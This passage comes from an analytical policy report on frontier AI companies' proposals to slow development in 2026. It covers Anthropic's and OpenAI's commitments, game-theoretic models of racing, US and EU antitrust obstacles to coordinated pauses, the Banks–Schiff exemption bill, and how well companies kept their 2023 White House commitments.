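The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes Anthropic, supports both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The speed limit is the most unusual part of the plan, and Parekh thinks no other head of a frontier laboratory had proposed one.

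Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. They give human control over the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control.

### What each company bound itself to

The promises were much narrower than the proposals.

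| Company | Position on slowing down | What it did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a law with a 60-to-90-day wait and capability thresholds | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait; next model's pretraining delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models paused |
| OpenAI | Wants shared limits on capability, with no first limit named | Embedded evaluators; a training delay in September |
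| Google | Hassabis supported the September essay | No comparable limit announced |
| xAI | Musk supported the September essay | No comparable limit announced |

All four companies signed the White House Accord, but its four layers of controls say nothing about pace.

Anthropic's steps are the most specific. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work during that time. It delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

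These steps are voluntary, and Parekh notes that Amodei called them experiments rather than permanent commitments. An outsider can't tell whether pretraining would have begun in November. Some other changes would be harder to reverse quickly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

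The 14-day delay is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models. Amodei responds that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

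### A toy game

A simple game shows why a company might want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first. Two companies each choose to be cautious or to race. If both are cautious, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they take more risks and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and its cautious rival gets 1. These numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

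| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is cautious** | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 1, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 1 | Company 2, rival 2 |

If the rival is cautious, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. The company does better by racing whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

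A penalty can change the result. Suppose a company caught racing loses F, and the chance of being caught is p. Its expected loss is pF, so racing is now worth 4 − pF against a cautious rival and 2 − pF against a racing one. Caution is the better choice if:

3 > 4 − pF and 1 > 2 − pF

Both conditions reduce to pF > 1. Inspectors therefore have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, and more than a quarter if it is 4. If the penalty is 1 or less, even perfect detection doesn't make caution the better choice. California's maximum fine for one violation, which is tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue, is probably in that range.

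Sandra Wachter suggests that governments could use penalties other than fines, such as holding AI companies responsible for more of the risks their products create or limiting their access to the electricity and water that data centres need.

### What the game leaves out

Real companies face this choice repeatedly, and a company that races now can expect its rival to race later. In the toy game, racing against a cautious rival gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3). If the rival then races in every later round, the company loses 1 point in each of them (2 instead of 3). If each round has a chance w of being followed by another, the expected number of later rounds is w / (1 − w). Even without a penalty for racing, caution earns more points on average if that number is above 1, which happens when w is above 50%.

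Recursive self-improvement weakens this protection. If a company expects whoever automates AI research first to win outright, it has little reason to fear later retaliation. Secrecy also weakens it, because a company that can race unnoticed for two rounds gains twice before its rival responds. Much of the important work happens inside the companies, on models that rivals never see.

The game also has only two players and two speeds. It leaves out the public, which bears much of the harm from an accident, so an outcome that both companies like could still be bad for other people. Inspectors in the game never accuse an innocent company, but real ones would sometimes mistake a permitted safety experiment for a banned one.

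Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a richer model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

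If every team knows the others' skill, the leading team chooses:

safety = lead over the second team / enmity

The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show why a race is more dangerous when it is close and the competitors are hostile.

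Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A leader that knows exactly how far ahead it is can cut its safety precautions just enough to stay ahead. This raises a concern about OpenAI's proposal to compare perplexity scores. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and an agreement to stay under a limit would need scores like these. The result is therefore a stronger argument against publishing capability figures without an agreement than against comparing them under one.

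### When each would slow down if sure of the others

The toy game changes if racing alone becomes less attractive. A lone racer may cause an accident that hurts it too, lose employees who care about safety, or face lawsuits. Suppose these risks reduce its payoff from 4 to 2.5. A company now prefers caution if its rival is cautious (3 instead of 2.5), but still prefers racing if its rival races (2 instead of 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the other would too.

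To find how sure it has to be, let q be the chance that the rival is cautious. The company's expected payoffs are:

caution: 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q

racing: 2.5q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 0.5q

With two companies, caution is the better choice for each if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will also be cautious. Nobody has to be punished, but each company needs good evidence about the other, which embedded evaluators could provide. Agreement is much harder with six companies. If one company racing ahead is enough to spoil the agreement and the companies decide independently, each has to be about 92% sure that each of the other five will be cautious.

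In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a number in the game. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust one another (a higher q), gain more from mutual caution (a payoff above 3), lose less when they are cautious and a rival races (above 1), gain less from racing alone (below 4), and suffer more when everyone races (below 2). The Hugging Face attack probably strengthened the last factor by making the dangers of a race easier to picture. Chip controls reduce the loss from being cautious while a rival races, because they give American companies more room to slow down before a foreign rival catches up.

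In autumn 2026, many of the companies' leaders said they would slow down together. Those statements don't show whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In both, each company does better if its rival is cautious, so it loses nothing by calling for caution and might persuade its rival. A company's actions before its rivals commit themselves are better evidence of which game it is in.

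### How the companies behaved

Anthropic's safety policy fits the prisoner's dilemma best. In the original 2023 version, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead. In the game's terms, Anthropic had promised to accept a payoff of 1 if necessary, then withdrew that promise when the outcome began to look likely.

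On 10 November, the day after releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Because of the change, meeting the threshold no longer committed the company to pausing.

Other companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two months after Altman had called for a slower pace. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Fable 5.2. On 29 November, a day before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

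These releases show that public agreement had not yet produced a slowdown that customers would notice, but they do not prove that the calls were insincere. Amodei never proposed to stop releasing models, and companies had probably finished much of the work on the November models before September. The pace of research inside the companies would be a better test, but METR's assessment of Anthropic mostly covers the period before the first essay.

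Stock-market listings add to the pressure, because a listed company has shareholders who can sell if it falls behind. In mid-2026, Anthropic called for the option of a pause days after confidentially filing to go public, according to Scientific American. Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when it made this call, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the listing. OpenAI put off its own listing, saying it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

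However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning it announced the six-week delay. They had started trading on the Nasdaq earlier in November after selling at $83, and had recently fallen below that price. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but it does count against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh the public interest against profit.

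The strict prisoner's dilemma can't explain the delay either, because a company in that game would never slow down alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model explains it better, because a leader in that model can put some effort into safety, but only as much as its lead allows. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The model would also predict that a company whose rivals have no waiting period would choose a short one, and Anthropic chose 14 days.

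OpenAI's September delay is harder to explain, since OpenAI was not clearly in the lead and said it acted "at a real competitive cost". But it had recently had the industry's most embarrassing accident, and another would have been very expensive. A company may slow down alone when the danger is mainly to itself, so the case for an agreement rests on dangers that would mostly harm outsiders.

### The objections

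**Slowing down delays the benefits.** Amodei takes this seriously, partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As a rough calculation, suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for 50 years, and a catastrophe would wipe it all out. A year's delay would lose about one-fiftieth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about a quarter of a point. This calculation leaves out that the people who die waiting for a cure do not get the later benefits, and that their loss is much more certain than the reduction in risk.

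Whether a delay reduces the risk depends on how companies use the time. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which is a real but limited benefit. Mowshowitz is more sceptical about alignment, because he thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. If careful work can't do that, a few extra months of it would not be enough.

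**Slowing down helps rivals abroad.** Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long they can slow down. He would protect the lead with tighter chip controls, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has room for reasonable precautions. Neither answer helps if the safety problem takes many years to solve, as Lifland expects.

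**Slowing down can protect the leaders.** Aidan Gomez raised this objection to Amodei's plan, and how strong it is depends on the kind of limit. If every company may improve only at a certain rate, the leader stays in front, whereas a ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. As worded, Anthropic's 14-day rule also puts the burden on the leader, because a model that only catches up with the frontier does not have to wait. Smaller companies therefore have less to fear from ceilings than from limits on the rate of improvement, provided the cost of proving compliance is low. They still have good reason to object if the leaders write the rules, and reaching such an agreement without breaking antitrust law is a separate problem.

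**The companies calling for a slowdown are causing the race.** In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The coalition accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also point to the commitments Anthropic dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists signers including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark. Some people who want AI to advance faster also signed. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters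 and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei partly answers this in his second essay. He argues that a careful company at the frontier starts a "race to the top", because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

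Mowshowitz replies that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead on safety from second place. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much of its good influence. That is a strong point, though a company in second place would have less to spend on safety research and less influence with legislators. The disagreement is partly about how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals compared with how much it has improved their safety, which nobody has measured.

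Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is the closest the company has come to a unilateral promise to pause since February. But he does not say what evidence would convince Anthropic, and he leaves the judgement to the company, so the statement would not meet the conditions for a credible pause that Anthropic set out earlier in the year.

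## Getting the agreement past antitrust law

A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did in November, without breaking antitrust law, but rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking one of the oldest rules in American business law. Companies that fear being overtaken therefore face a legal risk when they ask rivals for the assurance they need to slow down.

### What Section 1 forbids

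Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute from 1890, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs how an agreement harms competition against how it helps competition. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", which means that once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement exists, the court does not consider the reasons for it.

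Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants then have to show some benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff may still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs usually lose these cases at the first step, so the choice between the two approaches often decides the result.

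A joint pause looks much like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such limits as illegal per se. The Court made an exception for the NCAA's limits on televised college football, because teams can't play at all without agreeing on some rules, but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would have trouble getting even that exception, since they already release models without such an agreement.

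The Justice Department can prosecute per se antitrust violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made those subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. The subscribers have lost $240 million and can claim $720 million, all of it from any one of the companies that agreed to the slowdown. Google could easily pay that, but it would ruin most startups.

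### Why safety is a weak defence

The main obstacle to a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the Court did not need to decide whether low-priced engineering was dangerous. A court applying the rule of reason could not consider the argument that competition itself was harmful.

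The case for pacing is very similar, since it holds that competition leads AI developers to cut corners and endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. That is a good reason for a legislature to act, but it is hard to argue in court because the rule of reason mainly concerns effects on customers in the market and leaves little room to consider harm to bystanders.

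Developers would do better to argue that safer models are better products. Customers benefit from a model that does not attack other people's computers, and a shared test helps them find one. This argument works well for a test but much less well for a delay, because customers who want a cautious developer can already choose one.

Judges also have historical reasons to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had held back pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them. The companies settled. A common AI safety standard could also hold back safety technology if companies treated the agreed minimum as the most anyone needed to do.

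European law is a little more permissive. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a wider public benefit, such as cleaner air, can count as a benefit to consumers if the people who receive it largely overlap with the consumers. AI users are among the people a catastrophe would harm, so developers could argue that reducing that risk benefits consumers in the same way.

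The exemption is still narrow, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Restricting competition over a technology was enough for a fine, even though the carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up customers.

### Six agreements, from safest to riskiest

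Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) is an early study of these questions, mainly under EU law. It examines many proposed forms of cooperation between AI developers, finds possible conflicts with competition law in a number of them, and suggests how careful design could reduce those conflicts. It judges each form separately, which is useful because "safety cooperation" covers everything from publishing a test to shutting down a training run. The table applies mainly US law to six agreements that an interim protocol might contain, and its entries are predictions rather than settled law.

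| Agreement | Probable treatment | Reason | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a common test | Lawful in nearly all cases | Buyers can compare models, and each company still decides what to release | Open drafting and voluntary use |
| Exchanging warnings of attacks | Lawful if narrow | Technical warnings barely affect competition | Leaving out prices, sales plans and launch dates |
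| Sharing unreleased capability results | Rule of reason, with moderate risk | Rivals learn how good the next product is and roughly when to expect it | An outside evaluator that collects the results and passes on only what safety staff need |
| Agreeing on a release threshold | Uncertain, with a fair chance of the rule of reason | It resembles a product standard but keeps some models off the market | An independent body that sets the threshold, runs the test and hears appeals |
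| Agreeing on a common delay | Serious risk of being illegal per se | Customers wait even for models that pose no special danger | A specific danger and an end date help a little; a statute or exemption helps far more |
| Capping training compute | Highest risk | It limits development at the source, whatever a model can do, and cuts demand for chips | Little short of a law or an exemption |

Companies can abuse even a common test. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote to keep plastic pipe out of its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, a jury awarded it $3.8 million before tripling under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The AI equivalent would be a test that required developers to monitor every user, which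 no open-weight model could pass, however harmless.

Sharing warnings becomes legally riskier when companies also agree on how to respond. When Chinese developers distill American models, several companies could each spot part of the campaign, and they would catch more of it by comparing suspicious accounts. But an agreement to cut off the same customer could look like a boycott. Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members of the Frontier Model Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes his testimony as evidence that the law is deterring useful work.

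The antitrust agencies' 1996 guidance on health care gives developers who want to share capability results a rough idea of what the agencies once considered safe. It protected surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with no provider accounting for more than 25% of any figure. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. Developers would have struggled to meet it anyway, because there are so few frontier developers and three-month-old results describe a model that may already be on sale.

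A court would probably be more sympathetic to a threshold than to a common delay, because under a threshold the companies still compete, partly on safety. A developer that makes its model safe can release it at once and beat its rivals, whereas under a common delay it gains nothing by finishing its safety work early.

The legal risk also depends on how companies commit. Felstead applies the law to the pausing schemes proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which a failed test at one developer leads others to stop related work. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little concern because there is no agreement. A contract among the developers risks being judged illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

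A pause needs checks and penalties to hold, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use commitments, notices, verification and consequences for defectors to prove an illegal agreement. A vague understanding is safer in court but much less likely to work.

The same problem affects government testing. Suppose several developers are willing to give the government more than the 30 days of early access in President Trump's June order, but none wants to wait longer than its rivals. As Just Security notes, fear of antitrust law would probably stop them from agreeing on a longer period, even though the government might welcome it.

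### A lawsuit six days after the essay

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. By 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement largely in public and on a single day, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay. They also cite the employees' July statement as evidence that coordination had begun earlier.

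The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, but not to any company slowing down on its own.

The case looks weak on the public facts. Three executives praised an essay, but they named no speed, date or penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November. The subscribers would also have to show that they received less than they would have without the alleged agreement, which is hard when models are improving quickly.

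Still, public statements can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, brought a case against the marketing company Valassis, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to describe the terms on which it would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an illegal invitation to collude, without alleging that the rival had accepted. Anthropic's statement in mid-2026 that it expected to slow down if other developers verifiably did so had a very different purpose, but a cautious lawyer would notice that it has a similar conditional form.

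Asking for a law is much safer than making a private agreement. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, competitors may jointly petition the government, even for a rule that would restrict competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore ask Congress together for a 60-day waiting period, but they could be sued if they privately agreed to observe the same 60 days.

### Routes to legal comfort

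**Letters from the agencies.** A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These letters suit agreements that companies can describe in detail beforehand, such as a threshold or a testing scheme. They often take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered danger. But the agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer public health requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

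In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The guidelines didn't cover AI specifically, but lawyers could learn from them how the agencies would assess a joint project. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. RAND and the Law Reform Institute were among the organisations that asked for guidance on AI security, and Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

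Computer security offers a good precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies found that lawyers were discouraging companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and announced that antitrust law should not prevent it. Companies could still face private lawsuits and state enforcement, so Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The exemption may not have made much more conduct legal, as Just Security concedes, but it made it far clearer what was legal. The exemption is also provisional, and its future is uncertain. In February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

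**Standards bodies and joint research.** Two statutes guarantee that courts apply the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss if participants notify the government. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research and production, but companies working informally on an urgent problem may have no written agreement to report. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects standards bodies that are open and balanced and allow appeals. It protects the body but not the companies that take part, so it would be of limited use to developers that agreed on a release threshold through SAFA, their planned standards body.

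**Agreements sponsored by the government.** Official encouragement alone is not a defence against antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that claimed federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. Signing the White House Accord therefore gives the six companies no immunity. However, the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors, and gives participants a defence. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow AI development would stretch the Act, but of the existing routes it comes closest to Amodei's request for official mediation.

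Felstead considers a law requiring the slowdown the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. The law would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But Congress would have to pass it, which Felstead thinks is the least likely outcome in the near term.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. That seems right for the first few rows of the table, but of these routes, only the Defense Production Act might offer much protection for a common delay.

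### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create a narrow antitrust exemption. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill's text covers a much wider range of risks, including distillation and theft by hostile states, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other dangers likely.

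The bill would let companies share information and help each other in good faith on a covered risk. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, as long as they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific danger and the planned restriction. On its face, the bill could cover every agreement in the table, including a cap on compute.

Representative Bob Latta proposed an earlier, more cautious version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would protect exchanges of information aimed at coordinating a delay. The July bill also explicitly protects the agreement to delay.

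To rely on the exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served another purpose. It would also need internal controls on how its staff used any information it received. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a hostile state catch up.

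An article in Just Security argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. It is not a neutral source, because it was written by members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, but the purpose test is demanding. It may be too demanding for the agreements that most need protection. A developer in third place has an obvious commercial reason to welcome a delay that holds back the leader, and it could lose the exemption over one email admitting this. A careful lawyer might therefore advise against a joint delay.

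In other ways the bill is too loose. Companies have to notify the Justice Department but don't have to wait for its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last. The notice stays secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn why a model was late. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts among the things the bill would not protect. But the bill's explicit ban on them applies only to exchanges of information. Agreements to delay are limited only by the purpose test, which would probably rule out price-fixing. It is less clear how a court would treat an agreement in which one company held back its biology models and another held back its hacking models.

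These faults would be fairly easy to fix. Congress could require a short waiting period, make each exemption expire after perhaps six months unless the department renewed it, and publish a summary of every notice. But an American exemption would not protect a company from Article 101 when it sells in Europe.

The bill's supporters include Google and the advocacy group Encode AI, and the House version gained nine co-sponsors from both parties. AIP's page tracking the Senate version, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no step after the bill's introduction. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators also tried to put a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill, and had secured one at an earlier stage.

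### What officials and antitrust experts think

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration has been hostile to such an exemption. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would be barriers to entry that protect established companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, so his remarks are not agency policy.

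Ferguson is right that the combination could protect the leaders. But the two requests are partly substitutes, because developers that had to obey a legal speed limit would not need permission to agree on one. An exemption makes most sense as a stopgap that ends when such a law takes effect.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, while many would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert wanted the agencies to use business review letters and answer requests promptly. Another thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law, and a third preferred direct regulation of AI to any change in antitrust law.

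One expert objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, because *Professional Engineers* may forbid it and because agencies might then start excusing other agreements for whatever social goal was popular at the time. This expert still wanted guidance, since agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. That is a strong argument for guidance on tests and warnings, but a weaker one for guidance on a joint delay, because guidance can't stop subscribers from suing.

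The canvass is only a rough guide to expert opinion. The Chamber printed selected answers without names and gave no counts, so readers can't tell whether "most" means 60% or 95%. The question also combined slowing innovation with coordinating deployment, two things a court might treat differently.

### A real barrier or an excuse

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks. Antitrust law didn't stop Google from disclosing its Gemini incidents sooner, and it doesn't stop any developer from giving evaluators access or holding back a dangerous model. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption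 before addressing safety.

But the law seems to deter some useful work. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI expected cautious company lawyers to block most significant contact between ordinary employees of rival laboratories. Just Security also reports that staff at some leading developers say the same in private. This evidence is not conclusive, because lawyers are paid to be cautious and companies have an interest in blaming the law. The subscribers' lawsuit makes the lawyers' caution easier to understand, since it came within a week of a few approving posts on social media.

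Altman's view is compatible with Amodei's. Altman was talking about safety work in general, most of which a company can do alone. Amodei wrote that "some forms" of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. He asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). A waiver for conversations would help the companies share capability results, but it would not clearly cover an agreement to delay, the part of his plan with the greatest legal risk.

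Antitrust law is therefore a poor excuse for weak testing, late disclosure or keeping evaluators out. It is a real barrier to a common delay or a cap on compute, and a partial barrier to a shared threshold. Removing that barrier would not produce an agreement, because each company would still have commercial reasons to race.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to the waiver itself. Huamani and Chan quote him as saying that a few companies can't write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". He worries that a waiver could stop an excluded company from using antitrust law, one of the few ways it can challenge rules made by its larger rivals. If the leaders agreed that every frontier model needed a six-month audit by one of two approved firms, Cohere could currently sue, but under a broad waiver it might have no remedy.

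The Banks–Schiff bill only partly meets this objection. Smaller developers could use the exemption too, and they could still sue over anything outside it. But they would have no right to attend the talks or see the notice, and they might not know there was an agreement to challenge. A better exemption would give affected competitors a copy of any proposed restriction and a few weeks to object before it took effect, with a shorter period for emergencies.

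## Running and enforcing the agreement

Even an agreement that is safe from antitrust law needs monitoring and consequences for violations. The White House commitments of July 2023 had neither, so they are fairly good evidence of what companies do when nobody checks.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Press reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count.

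Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, about a quarter, and the whole team settled those scores together. Scoring by coin toss would have produced about 240 disagreements. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the promise to work on "protecting children".

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with four points (13%). Each indicator is worth about three percentage points, so the order of the top three means little, and the differences between commitments are more informative.

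| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% | Companies that made no such material usually got full marks |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research harms to society | 55% | The vaguest wording |
| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing it with the government |
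| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every listed danger |
| Work on society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
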